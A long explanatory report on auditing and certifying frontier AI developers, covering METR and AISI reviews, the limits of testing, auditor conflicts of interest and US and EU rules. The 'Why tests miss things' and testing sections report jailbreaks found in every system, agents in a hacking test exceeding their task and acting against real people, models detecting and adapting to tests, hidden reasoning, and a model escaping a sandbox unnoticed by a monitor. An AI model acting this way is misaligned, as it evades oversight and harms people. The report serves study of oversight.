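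Finding enough skilled auditors and persuading companies to show them everything are harder than paying for audits, which is unlikely to be an obstacle for companies that spend billions on AI. The upper levels also depend partly on hardware attestation, which is still immature.

### What outside reviewers have found

Brundage and colleagues found that most third-party testers at the end of 2025 had the same access as any customer, and that nobody updated their assessments when the model changed. One of the few exceptions was METR's October 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, which they count among the first level 1 audits. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models carrying out sabotage. METR (2025) read the report with and without redactions, obtained more evidence in writing and in conversation, and agreed.

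A larger exercise followed in early 2026, when METR worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether AI agents inside a company had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm deliberately. The companies let METR test internal models and read their reasoning, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Each company received a private report and could decide which non-public evidence METR could publish. METR thanks the companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* for more direct access and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations.

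METR's criticism became sharper in May, in the pair of reviews described above. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey of how staff used the model, that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR thought the survey showed little, because the sample was small, the questions were crude and people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. On the company's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. The criticism was useful even though nobody changed their mind about the risk, because a company that uses a bad method may misjudge the risk next time.

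METR carried out the closest thing yet to a deep audit at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, using the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In time and access, the work looks more like level 2 than level 1, but it covered a single question.

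METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company's stated aim was to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's account of what it shows.

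The same work also revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. In August the company had said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, and it called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. Someone with only the public report could not have known that the estimate was so close to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

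The terms of an audit can vary a lot even at one company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers another section of the August report, was based on the internal report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it redacted nothing and the conclusions stayed the same.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) then announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), the team's six members have company computers, desks and nearly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. A company without a veto can still withhold evidence, as the November redactions show.

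Governments have mostly tested models rather than companies. AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, testing abilities in areas including hacking, chemistry and biology. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found safety problems before some releases, and developers fixed them. Brundage and colleagues add that some of these tests included access to the model's reasoning and internal documents.

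AISI also attacks safeguards to test them. The UK government reported that AISI's testers needed minutes to find a general-purpose jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in a later one. The safeguards had improved, but the testers still got past them in every system they tried. An auditor who stopped after an hour would have missed the jailbreak and cleared the later models.

Testing can also cause harm. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had gone well beyond the task and used their internet access to act against real people. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. By October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had restricted internet access, added live monitoring and redesigned some of the tests, and could resume most of its work. An auditor who tests for dangerous abilities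 needs security nearly as good as the developer's.

### Why tests miss things

Proving that a model lacks an ability is harder than proving that it has one. When a model fails a test, the testers may have prompted it badly, given it too little time or left out a tool that a criminal would use. The American government tested Fable 5, but Amazon's researchers still found a way past its safeguards within days of the launch. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from CDT, a digital rights group in Washington, calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

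Even a well-designed test can miss rare failures. Suppose an auditor holds 3,000 test conversations with Heron and sees no dangerous answer. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so the auditor can be about 95% confident that Heron fails less than once in 1,000 conversations. With ten million conversations a day, that still allows up to 10,000 failures daily. The calculation also assumes that real users behave like the testers, but attackers look for questions that the testers didn't ask.

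Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI reports that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Car regulators had a similar problem with Volkswagen, whose engineers deliberately wrote software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced a diesel car's emissions until the test ended. A language model can learn to do this in training without anyone intending it, so an honest developer may not know that its test results are wrong. More realistic tests help, but testers will have to keep improving them if models get better at noticing small inconsistencies.

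Auditors have been able to partly check for this by reading the model's written reasoning, but that check is getting weaker. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 interviews with experts to assess how AI systems might become harder to audit. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had reported that many of the properties that make oversight possible were weakening in AISI's own pre-release tests, some faster than expected.

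One experiment measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any working. Gao reports that GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could solve problems that would take such a student about six minutes. If a model can do that much reasoning without writing it down, harmless-looking written reasoning is weaker evidence that the model is concealing nothing. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

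In another experiment, researchers told models to escape from a simulated *sandbox*, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. A monitoring program watched their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. These results show what models can do when asked, but AISI has no figures on how often they do such things in ordinary use.

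Timing is another weakness of audits. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. An audit just before release, like a licence that applies only at release, may come too late to catch them.

### What a clean report is worth

*Frontier AI Auditing* gives an example of a level 1 conclusion: after three weeks of testing, "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". This means that one team, with limited access and little time, did not find one kind of danger in one version of the system. A hurried reader might take it to mean that the system is safe. Financial auditors have long faced a similar "expectations gap", because the public assumes that a clean audit rules out fraud, which is much more than auditors promise.

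How much a clean result should reassure anyone depends on how likely the audit was to find the problem. Let *q* be the probability, before the audit, that Heron has a dangerous ability, and *d* the probability that the audit would detect it. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability after a clean result is:

*q*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *qd*)

Suppose *q* is 10%. If an audit that would catch the ability 70% of the time finds nothing, the probability that Heron has the ability falls to about 3%. If Heron often recognises tests, and the audit would catch the ability only 20% of the time, the probability falls to about 8%. Auditors should therefore publish an estimate of *d*, the chance that the audit would catch the ability, or at least the evidence for one. They could get this evidence by having someone secretly train a dangerous ability into a test model and measuring how often the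 auditors find it.

A clean compliance audit supports only the conclusion that the company did what it promised in the areas the auditor examined. It is no reason to think the promises were good. The audit is still useful, because a framework protects nobody if staff ignore it, and the prospect of an outside check may make them more careful.

Any clean report also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking slow-moving matters, such as how the company makes decisions, once or twice a year, with a new review after each major training run, release or serious incident. Automatic checks would detect daily changes in the model's behaviour. They want auditors to state what each conclusion depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and the conclusion to lapse when any of that changes significantly. If Larkfield gives Heron control of a web browser in November,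 a hospital shouldn't rely on a September report based on tests without one.

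## Who should audit AI developers, and what keeps auditors honest?

In most industries, the company being audited chooses the auditor, negotiates the fee and decides whether to hire the same auditor next year. Suppose two firms bid to audit Larkfield, one known for finding problems and the other for finishing on time. Larkfield has a clear reason to prefer the second. The stricter firm knows this and may soften its next report without being asked.

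In ordinary markets, a seller who does bad work loses customers because they suffer from it. But an AI developer that hires an auditor benefits from a lenient audit, and the people put at risk, such as patients in a hospital that relies on Heron, have no say in choosing the auditor.

Refusing a developer's money reduces the pressure on an auditor to please it, but doesn't remove it. METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, relies mostly on donations, but it can examine only developers that give it access. Many people able to test a frontier model have worked for a developer or might like to, and developers pay much better than auditors.

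### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on this conflict comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there with a high potential to pollute must pay a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator every year. To keep auditors independent, Gujarat already barred them from selling consulting to factories they audited and from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row.

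Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try something stronger. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose 233 of them for a new system, which ran for two years. The other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- a lottery decided which auditor went to which factory;
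- the auditors got a fixed fee from a central fund;
- independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, about a fifth of them;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers' readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust). Engineers who measured the same kind of emissions found that 59% of factories did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that should have failed. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the old system's incentives led to the false reports, rather than a few dishonest people.

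Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between factories. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest ones. Gujarat's regulator can close a factory or cut off its electricity, and it tends to save those penalties for extreme cases, so the worst polluters had the most to fear from an honest report. If the regulator had been unwilling to act, better audits might have improved the records without reducing pollution. Gujarat made random assignment part of its regular system in 2015.

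This is much stronger evidence than a comparison of industries, because the factories that got the new system were chosen at random. But the experiment tested all four parts together, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the lottery, the central fund, the re-checks or the bonus. It also concerned emissions, which an engineer can measure with a probe in a chimney. A second team could likewise repeat an AI auditor's tests and compare the scores, but two competent experts might honestly disagree about whether Larkfield's safety framework is good enough.

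### Enron's auditor

Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, approved the accounts of the energy company Enron for years while Enron hid debts in outside partnerships. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, a few weeks after cutting the profits it had reported for earlier years by nearly $600 million. In 2000 it had paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, mostly consulting, so a partner who challenged the accounts risked losing about twice the audit fee.

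Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites Andersen's collapse after the Enron scandal to show that a single fraud can destroy an auditor. Fear of that outcome did not keep Andersen honest. The firm earned more than $9 billion a year and could easily have done without Enron, but the Houston partners who decided what to approve depended on Enron far more. An AI auditor would be in a worse position than either the firm or those partners, since a specialist firm might have only two or three frontier developers as clients.

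Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act bans auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, requires each audit to change its lead partner every five years, and puts a committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, in charge of hiring the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers audit firms, inspects the biggest ones every year, and can fine or ban them. The board gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on listed companies, so an audit firm can't reduce the board's funding by taking its business elsewhere.

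The company still pays its auditor, so the American reform relies on re-checking the auditor's work, and there is some evidence that this helps. Several countries refused to let the board inspect local firms that audited companies listed in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared those firms with foreign auditors that the board could inspect. The firms open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Because the firms were not assigned at random, the two groups may have differed in other ways.

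Audit quality is still uneven after two decades of inspections. In 39% of the audits that the board reviewed in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board deliberately picks many of the riskiest audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Auditors also must not know in advance which audits will be inspected. KPMG, one of the four remaining giant audit firms, paid $50 million in 2019 after some of its staff obtained the board's confidential inspection lists and altered the files.

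### Boeing's own employees

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of its certification work. In 2019 its acting head told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. At Boeing, some 1,500 employees belonged to the unit that acted for the FAA, and a few dozen FAA officials supervised them.

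Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. During flight tests Boeing made the software much more powerful, and the FAA officials responsible for approving the plane did not fully understand the change. Faulty readings set off the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

A House committee that investigated the crashes found that some Boeing employees who represented the FAA had known about problems with the plane and not told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey that the committee obtained, 39% of such employees reported undue pressure. These representatives knew the plane better than any official could, but Boeing paid their salaries and decided on their promotions.

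In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on the agency's behalf, gave those employees advisers inside the FAA, and banned company managers from interfering with their work. The FAA must also examine a new safety-critical design more thoroughly before delegating its review. In 2024 an expert panel created by the same law found that Boeing's managers could still retaliate against these employees.

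A short-staffed AI regulator could easily drift into the same arrangement. It might first ask Larkfield's engineers to set up the tests, since they know Heron best, then let them run the tests, and finally accept their summary. Heron could also change after the regulator examined it, as the 737 MAX software did.

### What nine industries do

Governments have to decide which audits to carry out themselves. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American. The regimes covered areas including airworthiness, medical software, company accounts, the cybersecurity of nuclear plants and, in the EU, large online platforms. They divided an audit into three jobs: designing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. A public body can do one of these and leave the others to somebody else.

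Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing when an accident could badly hurt outsiders, the risk was poorly understood, checking was difficult, or the auditor had to handle sensitive information. They also did more in industries with only a few large companies. In nuclear cybersecurity, for example, public bodies judge the evidence and share the job of collecting it with plant staff. But a government would struggle to audit the accounts of thousands of listed companies, and private firms can add staff more quickly.

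Frontier AI looks more like the nuclear case. It has a handful of big developers, risks that nobody can measure well, and secrets that rivals and foreign governments would like to steal. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in the tests that matter most for safety, especially those that use a model's weights or other internal information. Private auditors, overseen by a public body, could check a company's management and security and run tests that need only the model's outputs. That public body might need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU.

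The study describes what governments have chosen but does not measure how well those choices work. It counts aviation among the industries with a large public role. That was formally true of the 737 MAX, because the FAA had the final decision, but Boeing's employees did most of the checking. The study's recommendations for AI are sensible, but they rest on analogy rather than on results like those from Gujarat.

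### Who has to hire an auditor today

Illinois will require frontier developers to hire an auditor from 2028, and is the only American state to do so. California doesn't require this, but in 2026 it began to regulate auditors. Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group whose experts advised legislators on these bills, describes two new laws. One asks a state agency to bring people together to write standards for *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), private bodies that a government approves to assess AI developers. The other sets up a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license IVOs, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

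In the EU, developers that sign the code of practice promise to have qualified outsiders test their riskiest models. A developer can skip outside testing if the model is no more dangerous than one that has already passed, or if it looked for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The second exception shows that qualified evaluators were scarce when experts drafted the code.

The broadest American commitment is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's term for AI. President Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed it on 29 September 2026. Under the accord, each company should have four layers of checks: controls that monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work,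 and an independent board committee that receives all the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The accord had no deadlines at first. The companies agreed on some in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

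The January standards are the companies' own rules for their controls, not standards for auditors. Each company will choose its auditor a month before the deadline for the rules the auditor is supposed to check, and the audit itself has no deadline. The board committee resembles the one that hires a company's accountants under Sarbanes-Oxley, but the accord has no equivalent of the accounting oversight board, which inspects auditors. According to Mascellino, Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

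The timetable may still help. It will give AI auditors paying customers more than a year before the Illinois requirement starts, and a company that has already hired an auditor may find it awkward to stop using one. But a developer that wanted a lenient review could meet every deadline by hiring a consulting firm that knows little about frontier models.

### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

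The ARI letter to the Senate in September asked for audits that were both mandatory and independent. The most detailed attempt to write such a system into federal law is the July text of the FRONTIER Act. It would give the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to write the rules for licensing. The text, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, works like this:

1. *Compliance audit.* Every year, a "large" developer hires an outsider to check whether it has followed its own safety framework. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have relevant experience but doesn't need a licence.
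2. *Licensing.* An organisation that wants to become an IVO submits a plan. The plan covers its tests, how it would prescribe corrections and check that a developer made them, how its methods would keep up with the technology, and how qualified its staff are. The Under Secretary can license it only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.
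3. *Adequacy assessment.* A "very large" developer hires a licensed IVO to judge whether its framework and practices keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, including when it uses models internally. The IVO decides how often to report, with a minimum of once every six months, and sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time.
4. *Correction.* The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about any problems. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer files a response with the government, including that opinion, and publishes the report with redactions.
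5. *Re-checks.* If new information overturns an earlier finding, the IVO has seven days to report it. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to see whether somebody else gets the same result.

Some of these rules address the conflict of interest well. Sending the report to Larkfield and officials at the same time makes it harder for Larkfield to talk the IVO into softening it first. The extra assessments could work like the engineers' visits in Gujarat, if the Under Secretary ordered them often and assigned them to a different IVO. The IVO also has to describe any limits on what it could see, so there would be some evidence if a developer withheld something.

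The developer still chooses and pays both its auditor and its IVO. Gujarat also had rules about auditors' independence, yet its auditors passed most of the factories that broke the particulate limit. The requirement that IVOs be independent of the AI industry will also be hard to apply, because nearly all of an IVO's income would come from the few companies it assesses.

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if its plan is misleading, if it departs from the plan in a way that seriously harms its work, if it breaks the Act's other rules, if it loses its independence, or if its methods become obsolete. The IVO also loses its licence if a model it verified turns out not to meet the standard for acceptable risk, unless it can show that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This gives the IVO a strong reason to report problems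 in writing. But catastrophes are rare, so a careless IVO might approve models for ten years before a catastrophe revealed its carelessness.

Revocation might also be an empty threat if there were only two or three IVOs. Accounting has had this problem since Andersen's collapse reduced the number of giant firms from five to four. In 2005 prosecutors charged KPMG with conspiracy over tax shelters, but they postponed the case when the firm agreed to pay $456 million, and later dropped it. Many observers thought the prosecutors were afraid that a trial would destroy KPMG and leave only three giant firms.

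Lawsuits would do little to fill the gap, because the bill protects a licensed IVO from almost all claims over a catastrophe. The one exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the victim must prove with clear and convincing evidence. The protection is this generous because few organisations would take on the work if one mistake could bring a claim for $200 billion. But the protection also means that an IVO's honesty would depend mostly on how often the government checked its work.

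The July text won support from both companies and advocates of auditing. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI backed parts of it in September, the first time the company had supported a federal requirement for outside assessment. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes auditing frontier AI, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions," according to Capitol Releases.

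Trahan's November revision kept the IVOs and, as Hashim and colleagues report, would leave stronger state laws in force, so the Illinois audit could continue while the IVOs got started. An IVO assessment need not begin until a year after the government licenses the first IVO able to do it, so under the July timetable the first assessment could easily come 18 months after passage.

The revised bill still sets no binding federal safety standards. This leaves a lot to the IVOs' own judgement, and a developer would prefer the most lenient one. A strict Under Secretary could refuse to license lenient IVOs, but a weak one might let IVOs compete on leniency, which licensing was meant to prevent.

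### Government evaluators inside the company

Under the SAFE AI Act, government employees stationed inside the developer would do the testing. "No industry gets to police itself," Representative Sara Jacobs said when her office released the outline. Her position contrasts directly with Trump's view of the accord.

This arrangement removes the commercial conflict of interest, since Larkfield could neither dismiss the evaluators nor pay them less for an unfavorable report. They would also see the model before anyone used it internally, whereas a visiting auditor sees what exists on the day of the visit. As public employees, they could get security clearances and use classified knowledge about weapons, which most private auditors can't.

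They would face other pressures. An evaluator who spends every day with Larkfield's engineers may come to see things their way, or hope for a job there, so evaluators would need to be rotated, as nuclear inspectors are. Sarbanes-Oxley bars a firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm during the previous year. A similar waiting period for evaluators who want to join a developer would help, although it would make the job less attractive to the people the government most needs.

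Political interference is a separate danger. A president who wanted to help one developer, or avoid bad news before an election, would have more influence over federal employees than over a private auditing firm. Publishing the evaluators' findings, with redactions, would make such interference easier to notice.

The staff could be fairly small. A permanent team of ten at each of five developers would require 50 evaluators, plus perhaps another 50 people at headquarters to design tests and cover absences. But a developer might pay these people several times what the government would. If the government couldn't hire them, the evaluators it did hire would depend on Larkfield's staff to run and interpret the tests, much as the FAA depended on Boeing's.

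### Comparing the arrangements

| Who does the checking | Independence | Expertise | Secrecy | Supply of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An auditor the developer chooses (Illinois, the accord) | Weak | Good only if the developer wants a serious review | The developer controls access | Firms can pay market salaries, but few have the skills |
| A licensed IVO the developer chooses (FRONTIER Act) | Better, but the developer still pays | The licence sets a minimum | One IVO may learn several rivals' secrets | No IVO has a federal licence yet |
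| A private auditor that a public body assigns and pays (Gujarat) | Strong | Depends on who is in the pool | The developer has to admit people it didn't choose | The same small pool |
| Government evaluators (SAFE AI Act) | Strong against companies, weaker against politicians | Access to classified knowledge, but low pay | Security clearances, though the state learns the secrets too | Hardest to recruit |
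| Company employees acting for the regulator (Boeing) | Very weak | Best | Best | Easiest |

The Gujarat system is the only one of these supported by experimental evidence, and a version of it could work for AI. Developers would pay a compulsory fee into a fund. A regulator would choose each developer's auditor from a list of licensed firms and pay the auditor a fixed amount that covered a thorough audit. A separate team would then repeat some of the work.

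The lottery is the hardest part to copy. With about five developers and even fewer firms able to audit them, a random draw would often repeat pairings, and others would be ruled out because the auditor had recently worked for the developer. The regulator could choose the auditor instead, since the most important thing is that Larkfield doesn't.

The re-checks have to be frequent enough to deter false reports. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from Larkfield and expects to lose that money if it reports a serious problem. If the regulator re-checks one audit in five, and a re-check exposes a false report half the time, the auditor has a 10% chance of being caught. The penalty for being caught would then have to exceed $20 million, or ten years of Larkfield's fees, to make honesty the better financial choice. A small firm may not have that much to lose. Re-checking every audit would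 cut the figure to $4 million, and this is feasible when there are only five developers. Deterrence is easier still if auditors are assigned centrally, because an auditor then doesn't lose its client by writing a harsh report.

CAISI, the federal body that already tests frontier models, would be a natural choice for the re-checks. It could repeat the most dangerous tests itself, since classified knowledge helps most with those. This would take fewer government experts than keeping a permanent team in every company, and it wouldn't give another private firm access to the weights.

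Re-checks are less useful for matters of judgement, such as whether Larkfield's framework is strict enough. A government body should probably set the minimum standard for these, because an auditor can't honestly say whether a company meets a standard that nobody has written. For the next few years, the most promising arrangement seems to be for government to test the most dangerous abilities and for private firms to check security, management and compliance, for a fee that the developer doesn't control. None of the three federal bills, as far as their sponsors have described them, would stop developers from choosing their own private auditors.

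## What would it mean to certify an AI system?

A certificate is a statement by an authorised body that a product or organisation meets a published standard. It is simpler than an audit report, which can contain many doubts and qualifications, so it suits people who will never read an audit, such as a hospital manager choosing between two AI assistants built on Heron. But the manager has to trust the steps that led to the certificate, and a weakness in any of them makes it less reliable.

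### From a standard to a mark

A bicycle helmet shows how the chain works when everything is fairly simple.

1. *Standard.* Experts agree on what a helmet must do. The European standard limits how suddenly the head inside may stop, to 250 times the acceleration of gravity.
2. *Test method.* The standard also fixes the measurement. A laboratory puts the helmet on a metal head and drops it onto an anvil at about 20 kilometres an hour. Two laboratories should get nearly the same result.
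3. *Certifier.* An organisation independent of the manufacturer does the testing. An accreditation body checks that the certifier is competent.
4. *Mark.* The manufacturer may put a symbol on helmets of the design that passed.
5. *Surveillance.* In a thorough scheme, the certifier later visits the factory or buys helmets in shops and tests those too, in case the manufacturer has switched to cheaper foam.
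6. *Withdrawal.* If the later helmets fail, the certifier cancels the certificate and the manufacturer has to stop using the mark.

"Certified" can also refer to quite different things:

| What gets the certificate | What the certifier examines | AI example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A management process | Policies, records and who is responsible for what | An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A well-organised company sells a bad product |
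| A product | The design, samples or test results | AI software in a medical device | The version on sale differs from the one that passed |
| A person | Exam results and sometimes experience | The AI governance credential of the IAPP, a professional association | The person's employer ignores their advice |

### Software that screens job applicants

The EU's AI Act has the most developed procedure for AI products. Suppose a Dutch company called Veldkamp builds a program on Heron that ranks job applicants for private employers. Once the rules apply, Veldkamp will have to go through these steps before selling it:

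1. *Classification.* Veldkamp checks whether the Act treats the program as high-risk. It does, and the European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software as an example. A tool that only converted CVs into a common format might escape, but one that ranks people doesn't.
2. *Risk management.* The company lists the ways the program could harm applicants, tests for them and reduces them. It might, for example, mark down people from one ethnic group. Testing for this takes data on ethnicity, which European privacy law tightly restricts. The 2026 amendments to the Act, published on EUR-Lex, let Veldkamp use such data if no other data would do, provided that it protects the data and deletes them afterwards.
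3. *Technical file.* Veldkamp describes how the program works, what data went into it, how it performed in tests and how a recruiter can overrule it. Much of this depends on Heron, so Veldkamp needs a written agreement with Larkfield on the information and technical access that Larkfield will provide.
4. *Assessment.* Veldkamp assesses itself. *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* sets out three checks: that the company's quality management system meets the Act, that the file shows the program does too, and that the design process and the plan for monitoring after sale match the file.
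5. *Declaration.* Veldkamp signs a statement that the program complies. It must keep the statement available to national authorities for ten years (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 47 EU Declaration of Conformity*).
6. *CE mark.* The company registers the program in an EU database and adds a digital version of the CE mark, the symbol found on European toys and chargers.

So nobody outside Veldkamp has to examine the program before it starts rejecting applicants. The CE mark is the company's own promise, which it can be fined for if false, rather than a certificate in the usual sense. If an outside certifier took part in the assessment, *Article 48 CE marking* requires its number after the mark. Veldkamp's mark will have no number, but few applicants would know this means that no outside certifier was involved.

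The European Commission's *Article 43* sets a narrow requirement for outside assessment. Among the uses that the AI Act itself lists as high-risk, which include hiring, education and credit scoring, only biometric systems such as facial recognition may need a *notified body*, an outside certifier approved by a national authority. Makers of biometric systems can still assess themselves if they have fully applied the official standards. AI inside products such as medical devices follows the rules for those products, which often require a notified body.

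The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring software without new legislation, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies. It currently has no results from self-assessment.

### The dates, and the missing standards

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. According to the amendments, the rules were delayed mainly because the standards and some national authorities weren't ready.

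Older products can also be exempt. If Veldkamp lawfully sells its first copy before December 2027, it can keep selling that version without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This spares companies from redoing finished work, but it also creates a strange incentive for software companies to rush a product out in November 2027 and then leave its design unchanged.

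A company doesn't have to follow an official standard, but the Act gives it a strong incentive to. If a company follows a *harmonised standard*, one that the Commission asked for and has listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the company complies with the requirements the standard covers.

The Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards in May 2023. They missed the first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, updated in October 2026. By then one standard was finished and the rest were still in development.

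The finished standard is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal listed it (Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says, "This standard changes everything." The standard covers how Veldkamp should organise its work, keep its documents and control changes, but it doesn't settle how often the program may wrongly reject a good applicant, which is what an applicant would most like to know.

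Standards for the product itself are harder to write, partly because experts disagree about what to measure. Guha and colleagues give the example of fairness, which has several technical definitions that can conflict. Suppose 100 older and 100 younger people apply for jobs, and 50 of the older and 30 of the younger applicants are qualified. A program that picked exactly the qualified people would make no mistakes, but it would select 50% of one group and 30% of the other. To select 40% of each, it would have to reject ten qualified older applicants and accept ten unqualified younger ones. Engineers can measure both kinds of fairness, but somebody has to choose which one the standard requires.

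That choice is partly political, and the committee members who make it are unelected. Many of them work for the companies concerned. In November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the EU's ombudswoman, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

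Companies that want an AI certificate today mostly turn to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*, from a German data protection site, discusses it alongside EN 18286. Both are management standards, but only EN 18286 provides a presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

To get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a company needs an AI policy, people responsible for carrying it out, and a method for assessing risks and effects on the public. It must also regularly check its own work and correct mistakes. A certifier reads the documents, interviews staff and looks for evidence that they do what the documents require. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

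The certifier doesn't test whether the company's models are safe. The standard sets no maximum error rate or level of danger, and the company largely decides how much risk is acceptable. The company also chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, so a customer should read the scope first.

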